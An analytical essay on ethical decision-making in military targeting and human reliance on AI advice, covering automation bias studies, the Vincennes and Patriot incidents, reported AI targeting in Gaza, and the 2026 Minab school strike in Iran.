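Suppose now that no drone can arrive in time, and an intercepted call suggests that the enemy will fire the rockets at a camp of the brigadier's soldiers in ten minutes. If the score is accurate, the test of consequences favours a strike. The test of principles gives no single answer, because the brigadier has duties both to protect the soldiers and to avoid killing civilians. Striking could be brave or rash, and declining could be restrained or timid. The rights lens draws attention to the mechanics, while the care lens could favour either the soldiers or the mechanics, because both have families.

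Kem would look to virtue to settle the matter, and then to the organisation's climate, culture and values. One of his examples shows that this may achieve little. An insurgent boasts that a car bomb will go off within 30 minutes. A company commander asks a Major Smith for permission to use "serious persuasion" on the man, with no trained interrogators present. The rules forbid it. Smith thinks the consequences favour it, because one man would be tortured but many lives would be saved. When he considers virtue, he thinks that some commanders he has known would uphold the law and others would put their soldiers first, and that his father would probably understand but his mother would be horrified. Kem ends the example by asking what the newspaper headline will be.

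Torture is illegal, so Smith should never have considered it. Kem defines the problem as truth against loyalty, which presents an illegal act as one of two right choices. Blanding (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Complexity*, avoids this by applying the triangle only to lawful options. Among those, Blanding gives the most weight to the leader's character and suggests using a person widely known for moral integrity as a guide. With the launch ten minutes away, though, the brigadier may be legally free to strike or decline, and people of integrity might disagree about which to do.

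The Australian list starts with the law but has no rule for resolving conflicts among the later questions. An essay on The Forge argues that the Australian force should adopt and enforce one dominant ethical philosophy. That would settle conflicts in advance, but it could lead to serious mistakes in cases the philosophy fits poorly. For example, an officer who considered only consequences might approve the torture, and one who refused any risk to civilians could never defend the camp. DEOMI leaves the conflict to the officer, who applies all six lenses, asks which option "best addresses the situation," and then asks what a respected person would say about that option.

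Each procedure ultimately relies on judgement. Walzer takes a similar view in the debate over soldiers' risks, where he thinks it would be presumptuous for philosophers in their offices to give officers precise instructions. That seems right for the ten-minute case, but it doesn't justify vague guidance in easier cases, such as whether to use a drone that is ready to fly.

### Rationalisation, probability and missing facts

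An officer can use these tests to justify a choice already made. *Theory in Practice*, a paper on professional ethics, calls methods of this kind quasi-reflective and blames them for moral error because their users disregard the limits of decision procedures. Kem's other example supports this. A man named Heinz considers stealing a drug that might save his dying wife. Applying the consequences test, he lists as unknown whether the drug works, whether the police will catch him, and whether its price will rise for other patients. Then, because he loves her, he concludes that her life is worth saving "in spite of the consequences", so the test has no effect on his answer.

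A written list at least lets other people see the reasoning. If a staff officer who prefers another option also fills in the table, the brigadier will have to explain the differences. This works only if the brigadier hasn't yet announced a decision and the staff feel free to disagree.

A second weakness is that the tests give officers no method for handling probabilities. Smith notices that torture would help only if the information were correct, but he never asks how likely that is. DEOMI's question about whether an officer knows enough is better, but DEOMI doesn't specify how much is enough. The newspaper test can mislead because it encourages officers to imagine how a decision turned out. An airstrike that killed thirty mechanics would make the front page, but a brigadier's decision not to strike, which left rockets in a shed, would go unreported. A fairer version would have the imagined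 reporter describe what the brigadier knew and could have checked at the time.

The tests also assume that the officer can see the facts that matter. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, people need certain character traits even to recognise a situation's ethical demands. DEOMI's procedure includes asking who has an important stake in the outcome, but a brigadier who has accepted the label "rocket store" will list the soldiers and the enemy and may not think of any mechanics.

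### Practical wisdom and advice from machines

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers may lose this ability to see what matters if they routinely leave judgement to AI. They start from Aristotle's distinction between technical skill, which follows fixed rules, and practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in particular circumstances. Practical wisdom cannot consist of rules alone, because nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter. People acquire it by practice, much as they become brave by doing brave things.

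An officer who repeatedly accepts a machine's recommendations also gets into the habit of deferring to it. Ringquist and Thompson call the resulting loss of moral skill "moral deskilling". They think it can happen even if the system's advice is better than the officer's own judgement.

They also use Aristotle's idea of *akrasia*, or weakness of will. It describes a brigadier who knows that the drone should fly but approves the strike because there is a quick answer on the screen. It fits less well when a brigadier has approved so many strikes that checking no longer comes to mind. Deskilling would produce this second kind of officer, who no longer has a better judgement to act against.

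One could reply that the system has taken over a factual task and left the moral one to the officer. Recognising a rocket store from the air seems closer to technical skill than to practical wisdom. A commander who relies on radar to locate an aircraft still has to decide what to do about it, and may have more time to think. If AI advice led to fewer mistaken strikes, the mechanics would also have good reason to prefer it to the brigadier's moral development.

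The reply works better for radar than for a system that labels the building a "rocket store". A radar track leaves the commander to decide whether the aircraft is a threat, but the label already implies that the building is a target and the people inside are probably not mechanics. If the system also lists only ways to strike, it has narrowed the choice of means, which is what Aristotle thought people deliberate about.

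Ringquist and Thompson accept much of the case for AI. They write that officers who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence, and that learning what a system can and cannot do may support good judgement. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure officers' judgement before and after using such systems. Their main practical proposal is for staffs to train both with and without AI, partly because they may lose access to it in war. Exercises are a sensible place to do this, because officers can practise judging buildings for themselves without risking lives if their judgement is worse than the software's.

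## How people respond to machine advice

An officer can misjudge a machine's advice on the first day of using it, whereas the loss of moral skill through deference would take years. Automation bias means following advice that is wrong or missing what the machine did not flag, and algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that is right. The brigadier could show automation bias by bombing a workshop because the screen shows 90%, or algorithm aversion by leaving real rockets in place because a computer, rather than a person, found them.

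### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as an officer would by bombing the mislabelled workshop. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of omission are harder to notice. If the brigadier's software marks weapons and vehicles but cannot detect people under a roof, an officer may take a screen without warnings as a sign that nobody is inside.

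Much of the classic evidence comes from aviation studies. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator study from the late 1990s by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. The researchers told participants that an automated aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were completely accurate. Participants using the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97%. In a small NASA simulator study from 1992, an electronic checklist advised crews to shut down engine 1, although the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to engine 2. Three-quarters of these crews shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the electronic checklist discussed much less information before they acted.

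A more accurate system can make its users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A force may still be better off with the more accurate system. If that system errs once in 100 cases and its users never notice, one mistake gets through, compared with five for a system that errs 20 times in 100 and whose users catch three-quarters of the errors.

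Algorithm aversion can occur even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. It receives less attention than automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues connect this difference to research on blame. People tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An officer who ignores a correct warning may therefore face fewer questions than an officer who acts on a false warning.

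An officer can follow advice that is wrong or reject advice that is right. Reducing one of these mistakes need not reduce or increase the other, because they occur in different cases. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An officer who accepts them all follows ten wrong ones. If a lecture on automation bias makes the officer suspicious enough to reject one recommendation in five at random, the officer follows eight wrong recommendations but rejects 18 right ones. A colleague who has a good independent check might follow only two wrong recommendations and reject nine right ones. General suspicion reduces the first mistake but increases the second, and only better evidence about the particular case allows an officer to make fewer of both.

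### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to advice. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. These 702 were among the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had surveyed for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

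Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more. In each round they gave a first answer, usually received advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". A short description presented the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

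The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

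Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them readier to accept correct advice. The count probably can't support that conclusion. For cadets, it is 229 rejections in 516 rounds, but 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in only about 258 of those. Cadets would then have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. But they had classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of the 229 rounds they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy for aversion and that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it. The experiment provides much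 better evidence about following wrong advice than about rejecting correct advice.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases, compared with 4.6% otherwise). They switched almost as often for a human adviser (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). The description of testing had little effect on the public. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as these comparisons do, for both cadets and the public, so the ratios are more reliable than the percentages.

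In this experiment, the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, because the researchers had set the accuracy at random. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the cadets had only a description of testing and no results. A contractor's brochure could influence a headquarters in the same way, so the brigadier has reason to ask for the test results.

The experiment can't establish why the cadets did better. They were already much better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, although five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more common in between.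 Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may have helped, but they did not test this by training some cadets and not others. In their analysis, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

The cadets were in their early twenties, not senior officers. They had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit and knew that nobody would die if they chose wrongly. A brigadier has decades more experience but may have used such software less. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, because participants had no opportunity to notice anything the adviser had failed to mention.

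### What officers say about their trust in AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers much closer to the brigadier's rank. They were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, according to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's account of the survey for the Modern War Institute. They were a convenience sample, so they don't represent the US military as a whole.

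Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when that number was highest. Officers also trusted internationally regulated technology more than unregulated technology. Their trust depended little on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it.

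Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic-level decisions and against the idea that service members defer uncritically to machines. Both conclusions go further than the survey supports. Its scenario described a technology in use during a war but did not mention a commander at a headquarters considering the technology's advice. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably carry over between levels of command, but suggests that researchers who disagree could write scenarios about, for example, deterrence or ending a war.

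A questionnaire rating also doesn't measure how much an officer relies on a system. An officer may distrust fully autonomous weapons and still approve a target too quickly when ten more are waiting. The preference for precise systems is reasonable, but people are more likely to miss rare errors when a system is consistently accurate.

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point result, because Lushenko compared the attitudes of cadets and older officers, while Kahn and colleagues compared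 the choices of cadets and civilians of the same age. Still, it makes it harder to assume that young officers who grew up with the technology will be cautious about it.

### Explanations, first judgements and forced checks

Research gives only limited support for the idea that an explanation beside the score would help officers recognise wrong advice. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In tests with clinicians, biased AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI, even when the advice came with explanations.

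One likely reason is that an explanation can sound equally good whether the label is right or wrong. An explanation is more useful when it points the officer to something they can check, as the heatmap did for the submarine officer.

Another proposal is that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This makes disagreement visible and stops an officer from believing afterwards that the answer was obvious all along. The West Point experiment cannot show whether it reduces errors, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. However, people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, which would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. A first judgement is also only as good as the evidence behind it. If the brigadier glances at a photograph of a roof and guesses "workshop", that guess is a weak reason to overrule a well-tested system.

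A forced check blocks a decision until someone completes a particular step. The review's emphasis on independent verification supports the general idea, although Kahn and colleagues' summary gives no figure for how many errors such checks prevent. A box marked "I have reviewed the intelligence" would probably help little, because an officer can tick it without looking at anything. A form that requires the date of the latest photograph and the name of the person who examined it is harder to complete without checking the intelligence.

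CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Adding a person also doesn't always improve the result. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the more capable of the two would have done alone.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a scheduled passenger flight, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. Writers on military AI often use the case as a warning, but they disagree about whether the ship's Aegis combat system identified the plane correctly. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, which would be algorithm aversion. French and Lindsay write that it misidentified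 the plane as an F-14 fighter and that nobody in the command crew disagreed, which would be automation bias. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives much the same account as French and Lindsay.

The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version. In a statement attached to it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that identification. Aegis accurately recorded the plane's position, speed, height and transponder code. The data showed a plane climbing steadily and sending a code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can use too.

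It was the crew who identified the plane as an F-14. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. An operator first labelled the plane "unknown – assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then saw a Mode II code, a military signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The inquiry concluded that this code had not come from the airliner. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the display, but the equipment did not automatically follow the selected plane and kept reading signals from around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. Another crew member then tagged the plane as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain.

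One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. So French and Lindsay are also wrong to say that nobody questioned the identification. The captain had intended to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter.

As the plane came closer, a petty officer repeatedly said it was descending and gaining speed, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The plane was actually climbing through 12,000 feet. The senior air-warfare officer passed the report to the captain without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the true height. The captain relied on a large screen that could not show height. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the plane might be a threat.

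Navy medical specialists suggested to the inquiry that "scenario fulfillment" might explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the recorded data. In scenario fulfillment, people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort information that doesn't fit. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same plane. Some of them thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged that it was not a threat, although the Sides was not in the gun battle.

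The US military was investigating its own personnel, and the inquiry's opinion that the captain acted prudently is open to dispute. Its account of the data deserves more trust, because it relies on recordings that contradict the crew's testimony, and witnesses on the Sides supported it. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The head of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

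Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes these events well, because Aegis made no recommendation about the plane's identity that the crew could follow or reject. The more serious failure was that people relied on one another's reports when accurate readings were available. The inquiry believed the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information. Something similar could happen in the brigadier's headquarters if an analyst sees two lorries, a colleague reports "rocket activity", and the brigadier hears "confirmed rocket store".

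### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the machine made the first mistake. French and Lindsay report that US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could veto an engagement but, on this account, made an error of commission because they were unwilling to overrule a computer whose judgement they considered quicker and better. The crews needed to question their instruments, whereas greater reliance on instruments might have saved Flight 655.

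Soldiers' trust in a machine depends partly on the organisation that trained them. CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and argues that organisations can use the same technologies differently depending on their doctrine, training and certification. Choices in any of these areas can introduce automation bias. Crews who are taught that the computer is usually right and that hesitation could be fatal may well not use their veto. CSET adds that organisations can reduce this bias, but that mishaps remain possible.

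In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces some accidents further back, to how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer had been running for so long that it tracked incoming missiles less precisely. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a software patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it. A crew that did not know about the fault could hardly have corrected it by being more alert.

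### What an officer can do at the moment of decision

The brigadier has 40 minutes while the drone is on its way, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had less than four, in the middle of a gun battle. The brigadier can use a few of those minutes to guard against both kinds of mistake.

The brigadier can first estimate roughly how likely the building is to be a rocket store, using only evidence other than the score, and write down the estimate with one reason for it. Ideally this happens before anyone looks at the score. If the score is already on the screen, a staff officer who hasn't seen it can make the estimate instead. A large difference between the estimate and the score gives the staff something specific to investigate, though it doesn't show which is wrong.

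It also helps to ask people what they can see before asking what they conclude. On the Vincennes, a useful question would have been "What height is it at now, and which display are you reading?" In the brigadier's case, it might be "What is in the picture, and when did someone take it?" If the analyst answers "two lorries and a closed door, last Tuesday", the brigadier has evidence to weigh, whereas "a rocket store" would only repeat the label.

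If someone suggests that the building might be a workshop, the brigadier should follow up by asking what would settle the question and giving somebody the job of finding out. Before the drone's pictures arrive, the brigadier should also say what they would have to show to stop the strike, such as mechanics at work or customers collecting cars. People who already expect to see rockets may easily dismiss a mechanic as a guard in overalls.

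An officer inclined to reject the recommendation can ask whether the same evidence would be convincing if it came from an analyst with a similar record. If it would, distrust of computers is a poor reason to reject the recommendation.

The brigadier should also ask what the system cannot detect. If it cannot detect people under a roof, the drone's crew should look for signs of them outside, such as bicycles by the door, even though nothing on the screen suggests anyone is there.

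## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The brigadier has 40 minutes to check one building. In Gaza and Iran, officers have had hundreds of targets that all needed the same analysts, lawyers and drones. Both wars give some idea of how officers use the four options under that pressure, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

### What large numbers do to a review

Suppose a headquarters has 100 hours of review time a day, and one building in every 200 on its target list has the wrong label. If it attacks 100 buildings a day, the staff can spend an hour on each. That is long enough to find a recent photograph, so assume they catch 80% of the errors. The headquarters then hits a wrong building about once every ten days. If faster software lets it attack 1,000 buildings a day with the same staff, they have six minutes for each. They can do little more than reread the entry,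 so assume they catch only 20% of the errors. The headquarters then hits four wrong buildings a day, 40 times as many.

The labels are no worse in the second case. The extra attacks account for a factor of ten and the thinner review for a factor of four. Hiring more reviewers would remove only the factor of four.

Seeking more information is the hardest option to sustain when there are many targets. Flying a drone over each of 1,000 buildings for 40 minutes would take 667 hours, so 28 drones would have to fly continuously to finish in a day. A force could keep its drones for the buildings where a mistake would kill the most people, but someone would need time to identify them. Delaying one strike causes little difficulty, but delaying a hundred makes the next day's target list longer.

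A force with more targets than aircraft should find it easier to decline a doubtful one, because it loses very little by sending the aircraft to the next building on the list. This holds only if the headquarters cares more about what it hits than about how much. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, who thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. In a headquarters that measures progress by the number of strikes, an officer who drops a target reduces that count.

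### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's armed forces have reportedly used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza since October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had since produced 100 in one day.

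Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that the system had identified about 90% of them correctly, and then let officers rely on the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A commentator named Bade gave GZERO Media a similar account, in which the army ran some tests and decided the margin of error was tolerable, and operators then accepted the recommendations "pretty uncritically".

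The sample gives a measured error rate, which is the sort of evidence the brigadier lacks and much better than a score on a screen. But if one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, Lavender had mislabelled about 3,700 people, and the 20-second check could protect almost none of them. It would expose a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been using a fighter's old phone.

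A real check would have taken many hours of officers' time, but a large army could have managed it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At 40 minutes each, 100 officers would have needed about a month. The army would have had to attack more slowly while fighting an enemy that had just killed some 1,200 people in Israel.

The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that combines intelligence about a person and attaches a score could fit either description, and the officers were describing what they did in practice, which can differ from what directives require. There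 is little doubt that such tools exist, since Human Rights Watch (2026) has also documented Israel's use of automated systems in Gaza, some of them using AI. The 20-second and 10% figures are harder to confirm because they depend on the officers' word.

### The thresholds that commanders set

People chose two settings that mattered at least as much as the software's accuracy. One was the score above which a person counted as a militant. An officer told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing depending on where the army set that threshold, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police and civil-defence workers.

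The other setting was how many civilians a strike was permitted to kill. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed 15 or 20 for a junior fighter and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, a New York Times investigation from December 2024, focused on this limit. It reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, including strikes on thousands of fighters and sites that had never been a priority. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct remained lawful.

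Under a rule like that, many people would still have died even if Lavender had made no mistakes. If it had correctly identified 100 junior fighters, the army could have killed up to 2,000 civilians in attacking them without exceeding the allowance. Commanders wrote the rule, and they could also have applied it to targets that analysts had found by hand.

The software still mattered because it made the target list longer. The allowance for civilian deaths applied to each strike and set no limit on the total, so the total depended on the number of targets. Analysts without the new systems had been finding about 50 a year. Strikes under the same loose rule would have killed far fewer people if the list had stayed that short.

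Delay protects civilians only when the officer chooses the hour with that in mind. In the brigadier's case, the workshop would be empty at night. But Abraham's sources said the army in Gaza often bombed marked men's homes at night, with their families inside, because the men were easier to find there. A program called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerted the army when a marked man had gone home.

### Maven in the war with Iran

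The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. In April, the White House put the US total at over 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

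Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (The Week, *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*). The Pentagon's AI chief told a House committee in May that the department's users had increased fourfold and its daily AI data consumption eightfold (Stanley, 2026). Neither statement shows how often the targets were right.

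Accounts of what the AI did vary. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. According to Albergotti, the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from lists that people had compiled over decades.

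Many people were working at once, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long each review took. The worst known mistake of the campaign involved a fixed site, and if Albergotti is right about the lists, most of the checking on such sites could also have taken place before the war, when nobody was in a hurry.

### The primary school in Minab

Some facts about that mistake do not depend on anonymous officials. On the first morning of the war, a Saturday and a school day in Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, used satellite images and maps to place the school inside the outer wall of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The building had once belonged to the base. Images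 from 2013 show a single site, while those from 2016 show the school fenced off from the base, with its own entrance. A football pitch was visible by 2017, and by 2018 the walls were painted pink and blue.

The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, the Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard, reports that the school had a lively website and had been online for years. It also found that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the cluster of buildings.

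The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. According to Airwars (2026), as of June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Guard base. President Trump said late that month, "I don't think it was us." On 18 September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had aimed at the building itself and had acted recklessly about the risk that it was civilian.

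The only explanations for why U.S. forces aimed at the school come from unnamed sources. In March, people familiar with a preliminary military inquiry told the New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the military's main target database (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Oman Observer, 2026). The Los Angeles Times later reported that the building was still listed as a naval facility. A source in a Washington Post story, also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called it a factory, and a second source mentioned an arms depot nearby. These descriptions may come from different records or refer to different buildings.

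According to two later accounts, the military already had information that the site had changed, but it never reached commanders. In The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. A US official told the Associated Press much the same. Both accounts may come from the same unpublished inquiry, so the second is weaker corroboration than an independent account would be.

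The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) covers what three sources told CNN in July. They said that the software used to develop targets had repeatedly warned its users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The bypassed warnings are more serious than the note, because the people preparing the target may not have known the note existed, while anyone who bypassed a warning would have seen it.

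### The death tolls

Death counts vary, partly because outside investigators could not enter Iran and the government shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

| Source of the figure | Deaths | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab on the first evening, via the Associated Press reconstruction | At least 108 | The doctors thought this an undercount |
| Iranian state media, via the Associated Press reconstruction | About 150, then 168 | The first figure dates from the next day |
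| Iranian state media, via the Washington Post story | At least 175 | Reported in March |
| Iranian state media, via The New Arab | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Final official count | 156 | Includes 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children |

The Airwars figure is the most trustworthy because its researchers spent months matching names to open sources. Iran's government had an interest in the number and used the figure of 168, including on "#168" pins on its footballers' jackets at the World Cup, but 168 is within Airwars's range.

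### Chances to stop the strike

In 2019, declining would have had almost no downside because no war was under way. The building would have dropped off the list if the analyst's finding had reached whoever kept the database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office criticised long-standing faults in the system. People later reviewed the building several times but did not correct the entry. An officer who approved the target in 2026 could not have caught the mistake by reading the file, because the correction was in a different tool.

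The warnings gave the planners a reason to look further. If comparing a target with a new satellite picture and searching for it online takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. They could have reduced the work by starting with the entries whose pictures were oldest, and by one account the picture of this building was seven years old. Even the full check would have taken little time compared with the more than 120 days that the Pentagon has since gone without explaining the strike.

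The American side set the deadline. Bloomberg News reported on 18 September that Trump had asked for an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. It is hard to justify setting aside the duty to verify a target because of time pressure the attacker created. There may have been a good reason to begin that morning, since the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, who could have moved if they had waited. That reason did not apply to a fixed target like the compound in Minab. The planners could have started the war on time and kept targets with old data off the first day's list.

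A day or two before the attack, reviewers would normally have gone through the list again. Albergotti's military sources said that a reviewer who noticed anything odd would usually have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. A reviewer who had only the old label and an old picture would have found that they agreed, because the two were not independent evidence.

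By the morning of the strike, checking had become harder. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and the teachers started telephoning parents to collect their children. Missiles reached Minab at around 11.22. A drone overhead would have filmed children waiting in the yard, but flying one over a defended coast on the first day of a war is much riskier than the brigadier's flight. Officers could still have delayed the strike, even without knowing about the school. An officer who believed the building was a factory should have expected it to be full on a working morning and nearly empty at night. Attacking it at night would still have been unlawful, but would probably have killed very few people.

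Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, argues that US forces could also have reassessed the target after the first news reports appeared and before they struck again. Iranian outlets were reporting a hit on a school from 1.47 p.m., and one chronology puts a second strike at about 2.30, which would have left about 40 minutes to read those reports. Witnesses describe the order of events differently, and the Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

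### Whether AI made the strike likelier

In March, blame for the strike seemed to fall on people rather than AI. Albergotti's sources, former officers and others familiar with parts of the campaign, said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. In much of the report, Albergotti describes how targeting normally works and infers what must have happened in Minab, which is reasonable given that it was written less than three weeks after the strike.

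Six months later, Bloomberg reported the findings of the military's unreleased inquiry, as described by officials. The officials called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures". The causes included gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI.

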